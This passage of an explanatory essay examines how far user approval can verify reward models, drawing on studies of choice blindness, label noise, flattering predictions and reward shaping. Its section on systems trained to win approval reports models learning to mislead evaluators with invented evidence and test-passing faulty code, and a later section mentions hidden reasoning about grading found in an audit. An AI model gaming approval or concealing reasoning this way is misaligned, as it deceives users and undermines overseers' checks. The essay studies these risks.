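Wu replies that the difference doesn't matter for training, because an annotator who notices an error and says nothing leaves the same wrong label in the data. But it does matter for anyone designing a check on a reward model. If people keep quiet out of politeness or self-doubt, a developer could get more objections just by asking, "Is this really what you chose?", but that question would not help people who didn't notice the error.

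Wu's experiment tested whether people recognize a single past choice, which is easier to get wrong than the general pattern of their choices. Participants had read two unfamiliar answers once and then saw only one of them, whereas professional annotation sites often keep both on the screen. The participants also may not have cared much about the choices, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

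A reward model's weights summarize many choices. Someone may forget which answer about Venus they picked but still know that they like short answers. Reilly and Doherty's students recognized their judgment rules two weeks later, when they probably couldn't recall how they had rated each roommate. Wu's 91% is therefore not an estimate of how often people would approve another person's reward model.

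### What reversed labels do to a reward model

To find out how much damage undetected swaps could do, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF, one of the feedback collections that Movva and colleagues analyzed, after reversing some of its labels. The Bradley–Terry formula shows why such damage can be hard to see. Suppose the better of two answers scores 2 points higher, so people pick it 88% of the time. If a software fault reverses 20% of the labels, the better answer wins in only 73% of the records:

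0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 12% ≈ 73%

A gap of 1 point also gives 73%, so with plenty of data the fitted gap shrinks by half. The model still ranks the better answer first, so a test that counts only correct rankings would show no change.

Wu trained two models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The smaller model's average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers fell by half when 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's gap fell by half at 33%. The smaller model's accuracy on held-out choices changed much less than its gap did.

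| Labels reversed | Loss of accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently than by the model trained on the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Smaller gaps between scores don't by themselves change which answer scores highest. But the random errors in the fitted scores don't shrink with the gaps, so more pairs end up in a different order. Most of these changes cancel out in the accuracy figure because they go in both directions. With 10% of labels reversed, the figures imply that about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

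Reversing labels did more damage when the pairs were close, where people's preferences are presumably weakest. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the ranking of 40% of test pairs changed, compared with 23% for the clearest 30%.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than random picks, as scored by the model trained on the original labels. Yet its own scores for its picks kept rising with the number of answers, because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. A developer watching those scores would have thought the system was improving.

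Wu set these error rates by deliberately swapping people's answers. Nobody does this in ordinary annotation, but software faults can have the same effect. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that people found only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Descriptions that would suit almost anyone

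People also tend to accept vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves in particular, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) describes a 1949 experiment in which the psychologist Bertram Forer gave people generic personality statements and told them the statements were about them personally. The participants rated the statements as highly accurate.

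*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would accept invented predictions attributed to an AI. The 238 participants gave the time and place of their birth, took a short personality test, and invested $10,000 of play money over ten rounds of a simulated market. Each participant then read three predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology and a personality analysis. The researchers had written the predictions in advance, and they did not depend on anything the participant had done.

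Half the participants read that they were "more likely to make rational investment decisions based on reason rather than emotion" and would earn above-average returns. The other half read that they were impulsive and would earn below-average returns. The three sources' versions opened differently but made the same claims. The AI's version, for example, mentioned the "digital echo of your actions". Lee's thesis reports the average ratings across the three sources on a 1-to-7 scale.

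| Participants' rating of | Flattering prediction | Unflattering prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 |
| Fit to them personally | 5.18 | 3.70 |
| Reliability of the source | 4.07 | 3.32 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 |

Participants accepted invented predictions mainly when the predictions were flattering. The average ratings of the unflattering predictions in the table are all below the midpoint of 4. The table therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Lee, Amores and colleagues draw, which is that people generally found the invented predictions convincing.

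Participants who believed the astrological prediction were also more likely to believe the AI's, although on average they rated the AI's 0.66 points more valid. People believed the AI's prediction more if they believed in the paranormal, had a positive attitude toward AI or were interested in their own investing. Older and more conscientious people believed it less. Analytical thinking, familiarity with the sources and self-reported gullibility did not reliably affect how valid people found the predictions. A developer therefore couldn't get more critical judges just by choosing users who know about AI or do well on reasoning puzzles.

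No participant saw a prediction based on their own investing, so the ratings can't show whether people would have preferred one to an invented prediction. The predictions were also about future behavior, not what participants wanted. Some participants who rejected the unflattering prediction may have had good evidence against it from the game they had just played.

Descriptions of a reward model can easily be just as vague. "You want your coffee quickly, but not at the cost of an accident" fits the coffee robot's owner, most neighbors and the misfit model. A developer could instead turn the weights into specific claims, including one for each feature with a weight of zero. For the misfit model, one claim would be "You would let the robot carry coffee over your laptop to go 20 centimeters per second faster." The owner would reject this sentence immediately, even if they had overlooked the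 zero in a list of weights.

Foils, which are altered copies of a person's profile, also help, but a foil should be as flattering as the real profile. If the real profile emphasizes honesty and the foil emphasizes laziness, the person may pick the real one only because it is more flattering.

### Choices that move toward the model

In the cases so far, a model or description misrepresented a person's preferences, which stayed the same. A person's choices can also change to fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to cause this change in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, because fitted rewards are wrong when people don't choose in the way the fitting formula assumes.

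Participants learned the rules of a driving game and then compared short clips of a car. In a simplified example, the car loses 1 point per move and gains 1 per coin and 50 for reaching a goal ten moves away. In clip A, the car makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins. In clip B, it makes three moves toward the goal and picks up none.

| | Clip A: away from the goal | Clip B: toward the goal |
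|---|---|---|
| Reward within the clip | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves left to the goal | 13 | 7 |
| Best possible total for the trip | −1 − 13 + 50 = 36 | −3 − 7 + 50 = 40 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

Two people who want the same thing from the car can prefer different clips. One who judges by total reward prefers clip A, while one who judges by regret, the reward lost by not making the best decisions, prefers clip B.

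In the first experiment, with about 40 people per group, some participants saw each clip's summed reward next to it, some saw its regret, and some saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but seeing either number moved their choices significantly toward the matching formula. In the second experiment, with ten people per group, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it, which also moved their choices significantly toward the matching formula.

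Training did not always carry over to a new game with different rules. People trained to use summed reward still moved toward it, but people trained to use regret did not move further toward regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired them. The regret group also had less room to improve, since untrained people's choices already fit regret better than trained people's choices fit summed reward.

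Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly toward summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with chance events, another wording moved people significantly toward a formula the researchers did not intend. Each of these groups had only nine or ten people.

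Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see such methods as a way to collect better data. They aim to change how people express their preferences when they choose, not the preferences themselves. The learned rewards support this view. In eight of ten comparisons, rewards fitted to influenced choices led to near-optimal behavior more often than rewards fitted to ordinary choices, although the researchers judged this from graphs rather than statistical tests.

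The training may also have changed people to fit the model. People trained to use summed reward in the original game made choices that matched the formula's predictions much more closely, but the rewards fitted to their choices produced near-optimal behavior less often than those fitted to untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute the worse behavior to the difficulty of identifying a reward from summed scores, which Knox and colleagues had analyzed earlier. A developer who checked only how well the model predicted these people's choices would have seen an improvement.

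The experiments can't show whether such methods also change people's values, because every participant was assigned a reward. The displayed numbers also came from the true reward. A developer who has only a learned reward might display "6 points" beside the route over the laptop and "4 points" beside the route around it. Nobody has tested this with the coffee robot's owner, but participants in the first experiment followed the numbers without being asked to. If the owner did the same, the misfit model would predict the owner's next choices better and so look more accurate.

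### Systems trained to win approval

Training can also change the system's answers so that people approve them more often, even when the answers are no better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. People judged whether outputs from before and after each model's training were correct. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each one. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

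| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward fit to people's ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward fit to general votes between chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

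The last two columns are false acceptance rates for single outputs, not for reward models. After training, approval rose but correctness hardly improved. The question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote. The evaluators didn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on the answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's.

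*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the original study's code and found that the models had little chance of learning to be correct. During training, the question-answering model received only the beginning of each passage, which did not contain enough information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions correctly. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

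Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general chatbot votes, using full passages, a newer model and other changes to make the setup more realistic. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they did not see the original pattern, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls. They had the resources to rerun only this setting, and they did not repeat the human evaluation.

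Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that it had left the information out intentionally, because real evaluators with limited time can't check long articles either. Chandna and colleagues reply that Wen's team never mentioned this choice in the original paper. They accept that training on approval can encourage systems to mislead people, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they dispute that the 2024 experiment shows how often ordinary training has this effect.

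A narrower lesson holds despite their criticism, and it also applies to the coffee robot. The robot's reward model had no evidence about the laptop, and the one in the question task had no evidence about the truth. In both cases, training could improve only the features that the reward model responded to. The owner can see the laptop under the robot's path, but an evaluator with three minutes may judge an answer by the same things as the reward model, such as how convincing it sounds. Approval is then a poor test of the answer, because training has already improved what the evaluator is judging.

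### An unnoticed misfit or a change of mind

People can also approve a model that contradicts their earlier choices because they have changed their minds. Suppose the coffee robot's owner approves the model with a weight of 0 for the laptop. The owner may have overlooked the zero, or may have bought a cup with a lid since making the forty comparisons and no longer care where the robot carries it. Approval is a mistake only in the first case, but the owner gives the same answer in both.

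Choice blindness experiments suggest that seeing a model might change what its owner wants. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that earlier studies found people liked a rejected option more within seconds of being given it as if they had chosen it. Wu cites experiments in which such changes carried over into later choices between faces, and in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. Someone could therefore approve a model that didn't fit them, and their preferences could then shift toward it.

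Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by randomly showing each owner one of two models, one with a laptop weight of 0 and the other with a weight of −10. Before and after seeing the model, owners would choose between a fast route over the laptop and a slower one around it. The table uses invented numbers to show how often they would choose the fast route.

| What happened | Owners who saw a weight of 0 | Owners who saw a weight of −10 |
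|---|---|---|
| They overlooked the weight | 20% before, 20% after | 20% before, 20% after |
| The model changed their preference | 20% before, 50% after | 20% before, 10% after |
| They changed their minds for another reason, such as a lid | 20% before, 50% after | 20% before, 50% after |

In every cell, 90% of owners might approve the model they saw, so approval alone could not distinguish the three rows. Asking again a month later would show whether a change lasted. In the study by Yun and colleagues, a doctoral student rated the importance of a stable country at 5, then agreed with a language model's rating of 2. If he still chose 2 when asked again weeks later, with no explanation in front of him, that would be better evidence that the rating described him.

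Researchers could also show the owner an earlier choice to go around the laptop, next to the model's route over it. An owner who had overlooked the weight would probably ask for a correction, and one who had changed their mind could say why. But the reason alone would not prove that they had changed their mind, since people in choice blindness experiments gave confident reasons for choices they never made. If the owner says the lid made the difference, the researchers can take it off and ask again. An owner who gave the real reason should now want the robot to go around the laptop.

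## How far user approval can serve as a safety check

Users who sometimes approve bad models can still give a developer useful information, as long as they are more likely to approve good ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an approval should raise the probability that a model is good.

### What one approval is worth

Suppose a share h of the updates to an AI system help, users approve a share t of those, and f is the false acceptance rate. Then

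P(update helps, given approval) = h × t / (h × t + (1 − h) × f)

Two of these numbers come from Solomon and colleagues' study of agent updates. In that study, 65% of updates helped, and participants accepted 58% of harmful ones after watching the corrected board and 27% after watching the contrast board. We assume that users approve 85% of helpful updates. Out of 1,000 updates, 650 would help and 350 would not.

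| | Users accept 58% of harmful updates | Users accept 27% of harmful updates |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful updates approved | 553 | 553 |
| Harmful updates approved | 203 | 95 |
| Chance that an approved update helps | 73% | 85% |
| Chance that a rejected update is harmful | 60% | 72% |

Without asking any users, a developer would already expect an update to help 65% of the time. Approval from the less careful users raises that by only 8 percentage points, to 73%.

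Each approval multiplies the odds that an update helps by t / f, which is about 1.47 for the less careful users and 3.15 for the more careful ones. Three approvals from less careful users therefore provide about as much evidence as one from a more careful user, but only if the three make their mistakes independently. Users who all watch the same unrevealing board will tend to overlook the same lava, so their combined approvals provide less evidence than this calculation suggests.

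To raise the chance from 65% to 99% with a single approval, users would need a much lower error rate, accepting no more than about 1.6% of harmful updates.

The 58% and 27% are only illustrations outside that game, because the participants knew the scoring rule and the rate for a particular error can be far worse than the average. If owners of the coffee robot approve 85% of good models and also 85% of models that wrongly ignore the laptop, then t / f is 1, and their approval is no evidence that a model accounts for the laptop.

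### Building approval into training

Some methods use people's judgments to change the reward itself. *Iterative Reward Shaping Using Human Feedback For Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues, 2023) proposes using user feedback to automate the trial and error developers often use to correct a reward. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) instead has a person judge explanations of the reward to find errors before the system acts on them.

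One example is a self-driving car that learns a reward function from ranked trajectories. In the data, the driver always stops for a person walking dogs, and no dog crosses alone. At least four reward functions fit these data. They reward stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. The driver wants the car to stop for pedestrians or dogs. If it learns to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, it may not stop for a dog on its own.

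The program uses the Bradley–Terry formula to find the most probable reward function given the rankings. It then takes test situations from the training data, such as a person crossing with two dogs, and shows a human tester the reward for each one and how much each feature contributes to it. A follow-up paper, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), gives sample contributions of 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for their combination and 0.1 for other objects. The car behaves correctly here, but a tester who wants it to stop for any dog should find 0.15 too low and reject the explanation.

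A tester who rejects an explanation can write down the correct contributions, if they know them. Otherwise the program explains another plausible reward function, and the tester chooses whichever explanation is closer to the right reasoning. If the tester can't decide, the program can generate more alternatives. It then rules out the reward functions that conflict with the tester's answers, finds the most probable one left, and repeats the tests until the tester approves the explanation in every test situation.

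When the reward is a weighted sum, the most informative format shows the weights, so one exact correction determines the whole reward function. Choosing between two explanations is less informative. Mahmud and colleagues prove that each choice between randomly generated explanations halves the remaining possibilities on average, so ruling out 99% of them takes about seven choices. They caution that real explanations may not behave like random ones. Their experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

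The method worked well in most of five simulated tasks. In one of them, Lava Land, the training data never contained lava, just as the coffee robot's never contained a laptop. An earlier version of the paper, *REVEALE*, reports an average score of −6.5 for agents that learned from ranked trajectories alone. Adding choices between explanations raised the average to −2.5, the best possible score. More trajectories would not have replaced those choices. For weighted sums, accuracy in new situations stopped improving after 128 trajectories, because the extra ones came from the same source and contained nothing new.

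The explanation format could also make the result worse. Saliency maps, one of the formats, showed how strongly a feature affects the reward but not in which direction. In the dog task, they showed that dogs mattered but not whether stopping for them should raise or lower the reward. Feedback on these maps lowered the average score from −6.1 to −13.5, although the feedback was correct.

### When the tester approves a wrong explanation

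Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants, and their analysis assumes that all feedback is correct. The results therefore show what the method can do with a tester who makes no mistakes, but not how often real people would approve a wrong explanation.

The coffee robot's owner would see the weights +1 for speed, −2 for spilling and 0 for the laptop. The owner could catch the zero even if no test situation included a laptop. If they approved the list anyway, the program would treat it as exactly true. Every reward function with a different explanation would get a probability of zero, including the owner's real one, which has a weight of −10 for the laptop. Later comparisons could not raise that probability, because Bayes' rule would multiply their evidence by zero. If the owner rejected the same list a week later, no reward function could satisfy both answers.

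In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, μ set how strongly participants' corrections counted. Treating an approval as certainly correct is like making μ infinite. For neural networks, Mahmud and colleagues use a softer penalty, so a wrong approval distorts the learned reward but doesn't rule out the correct one. The follow-up paper leaves to future work any guarantees that hold when the tester is inaccurate.

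A developer could instead treat approval as fallible evidence. Suppose the program assigns a 20% chance that the laptop's true weight is −10 and an 80% chance that it is 0, and that owners approve 90% of correct lists and 60% of lists that wrongly ignore the laptop. If the owner approves a list that gives the laptop a weight of 0, the chance that the true weight is −10 falls only from 20% to 14%, so the robot would still have good reason to ask before carrying coffee over a laptop.

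### A test with planted errors

To use approval as a safety check, a developer has to know how often people approve wrong reward models. The test below combines methods from earlier experiments to measure this.

| Part of the test | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Models of other users | People approve any sensible description | Consent from those users, and a check that their models really fit badly |
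| Planted errors | People overlook what a model gets wrong or leaves out | Someone has to think of realistic errors |
| Held-out choices | People approve a flattering but inaccurate model | More questions for every user |
| Situations where candidate models disagree | People judge only easy cases | Fitting several models and simulating the behavior each one produces |
| A reported false acceptance rate | A high approval rate hides missed errors | Hundreds of judgments of models known to be wrong |

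For the coffee robot, the developer would first ask each owner ten questions about routes near a laptop, fit the model to five of the answers and hold out the other five. If an owner chooses the route around the laptop in all five held-out answers, a model with a laptop weight of 0 is almost certainly wrong for them, so the developer can use it as a planted error.

Suppose 200 such owners each judge four models, one at a time and in random order. For each model, they read specific claims about what the robot would do and watch it in situations where candidate models would lead to different behavior. They then say whether they would let the robot follow the model. The results in this table are invented.

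| Model | Owners who approve it |
|---|---|
| Their own | 170 (85%) |
| A stranger's | 110 (55%) |
| Their own, with the laptop's weight set to 0 | 116 (58%) |
| Their own, with a reward for spilling | 4 (2%) |

The developer should report the two planted errors separately. Their combined false acceptance rate is 30%, which is not close to the rate for either one. If the errors in real models are mostly missing features, the relevant figure is the 58% rate for that error.

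When a user approves a stranger's model, the user's held-out choices can help show whether that was a mistake. The test is whether the stranger's model predicts those choices much worse than the user's own model does. But with twenty held-out choices, the margin of error on a model's accuracy is about 20 percentage points, and with a hundred it is still about 9.

Owners may also be more suspicious in a test where most of the models are wrong than at home. Solomon and colleagues cite earlier research in which users often kept or increased their trust after an update, whether or not the system had improved. To measure how carefully owners normally check, the developer could occasionally plant an error in a routine request for approval. The wrong model should never control the real robot, and the developer should tell the owner about the error immediately, since choice blindness experiments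 suggest that people can come to prefer an option they have mistakenly accepted as their own.

Demonstrating a very low error rate takes many tests. To be 95% confident that users accept fewer than 1.6% of errors, the developer would need to plant nearly 190 errors and find that users accept none of them. That result would apply only to errors like the planted ones. The analysis of feedback data by Movva and colleagues could suggest where to plant errors, because it identifies preferences that people's choices could not test.

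### Models fit to many people

When a reward model is fit to thousands of annotators, nobody can recognize it as their own. People can still say whether they accept it as a compromise, but their approval rate is hard to interpret. Suppose 60% of people want short answers and 40% want long ones. A model that rewards short answers might get 60% approval even if it has no errors, and one that also rewards invented citations might get the same 60% if nobody notices they are invented.

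When one person rejects such a model, the developer can look at what annotators chose in similar cases. Suppose a user objects that the model ranks a blunt answer above a tactful one. If most annotators preferred the tactful answer, the model fits their choices badly, and the developer should correct it. If most preferred the blunt one, the user disagrees with the majority. The model may still be unfair to people like them, but fitting the annotators' choices more accurately won't fix that. If annotators never compared blunt and tactful answers, the model's ranking is a guess, and the developer needs new comparisons.

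Lee and colleagues' food donation project avoided some of this confusion by building a separate model for each person and then combining the models' rankings. Participants could judge whether their own model represented them before anyone asked whether the combination was fair. Building individual models takes far more effort per person than pooling everyone's choices, and most chatbot users would probably not answer fifty questions to get their own model.

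Developers could also publish a list of the features their reward model responds to, so that people whose choices were not used to train it could criticize it. For example, Movva and colleagues found that LMArena voters penalized refusals. Anyone who read that could object to training a chatbot on that preference, including people whom the chatbot might harm.

Users can object to what is on such a list more easily than they can notice what is missing. Its labels may also be misleading, as some of SARM's were, and even an accurate list doesn't show how far training will push a feature such as length. The developer could publish example answers from before and after training next to each feature, and let outside critics choose some of the prompts.

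### Why developers should still ask users

Users know things about their aims that the recorded choices don't show. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, people described their own weights more accurately than strangers who had seen the same choices. Users can also reject an explanation that fits the data perfectly but makes no sense. In a route-planning task that Mahmud and colleagues designed, roads with good mobile reception also tended to have bad accident records. A program could conclude from this data that drivers dislike good reception. Most drivers would see the mistake on reading that explanation, but more data from the same roads might never reveal it.

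User approval is a useful check for gross errors, even if people miss subtle ones. In Bıyık's driving study, most participants gave low ratings to cars that followed randomly altered rewards. A developer who skipped this check could release a system with faults that almost any user would have noticed.

People also have a claim to be asked about a system that acts for them, even if their answer doesn't make it more accurate. They may want to refuse a model that describes them correctly. Some ChatGPT users interviewed by Monteiro and colleagues did so when they saw accurate inferences that they thought the system should not have made. But the person who supplied the choices isn't the only one with this claim. If the laptop on the table belongs to a colleague, the robot's owner can't consent to the risk on the colleague's behalf.

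### Where approval is least reliable

Users can judge only the situations they see or think of. A robot's owner may approve every trip it made this year without having considered what it would do during a fire alarm. Asking more owners won't help much if none of them thinks of the alarm either, so someone has to look for rare situations deliberately.

Users may know what they want from a system even when they can't check its work. Someone who can't read code can still say that a program must not delete their files. But they can't tell from the code whether it will, so their approval is weak evidence that the program meets their requirement. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, even students who could program and run tests approved nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs. Developers need tests or expert reviewers to establish whether a program meets users' requirements.

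Approval also loses value when a developer keeps revising a model until the user says yes, even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose users approve 85% of good models and 27% of misfit ones each time they look, and the developer allows three attempts, changing only the wording of the explanation. If the user's answers are independent, the chance that a misfit model gets approved at least once rises from 27% to 61%. If 65% of the models are good to begin with, the chance that an approved model is good drops from 85% to 75%.

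The procedure of Mahmud and colleagues also repeats until the tester approves everything, but it tries new reward functions instead of rewording an old explanation. The repetition is harmless if the tester is perfect, but each round gives a fallible tester another chance to approve a wrong explanation. A developer could reduce this risk by recording every rejection and having a different person make the final judgment, using situations not used in the revisions.

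Training a system directly on approval is a more powerful version of the same process. Separate evaluators then help only if they can detect errors the original evaluators missed, for instance because they have more time or better access to the facts.

### Text descriptions of a model's internals

Researchers can also look for problems inside a system instead of judging only its outputs. Anthropic has developed tools that translate a language model's internal activity into ordinary text. These tools describe the AI system that a reward model helps train, not the reward model itself, but they could reveal that the system has learned to please its evaluators.

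*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the language model turns a list of internal numbers into a text description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. Training favors descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers, but the training goal does not require the text to be true or even readable.

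The descriptions have still been useful to auditors. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. In an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers found reasoning about how the model's work would be graded that did not appear in its written output. A user who saw only a good answer could not know about this reasoning.

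According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic wants better tools of this kind because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. Lindsey's team considers monitors that inspect internal activity not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, but they can already help find problems that people might miss when reading a model's outputs.

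The descriptions often get the theme right but the details wrong. The tool may claim that a passage names a particular king when it only mentions a historical dynasty. Similarly, the coffee robot's owner might approve the text "the robot is trying to deliver coffee without damaging anything", even though the robot gives the laptop no weight.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for claims that recur across neighboring words, which are more likely to be true, and check their conclusions with other methods. In one check, they edited a description of the model's planned rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse". They then converted the edit back into numbers and added it to the model's internal activity. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. An owner with only the text could check more simply by putting an old laptop on the table and watching where the robot goes.
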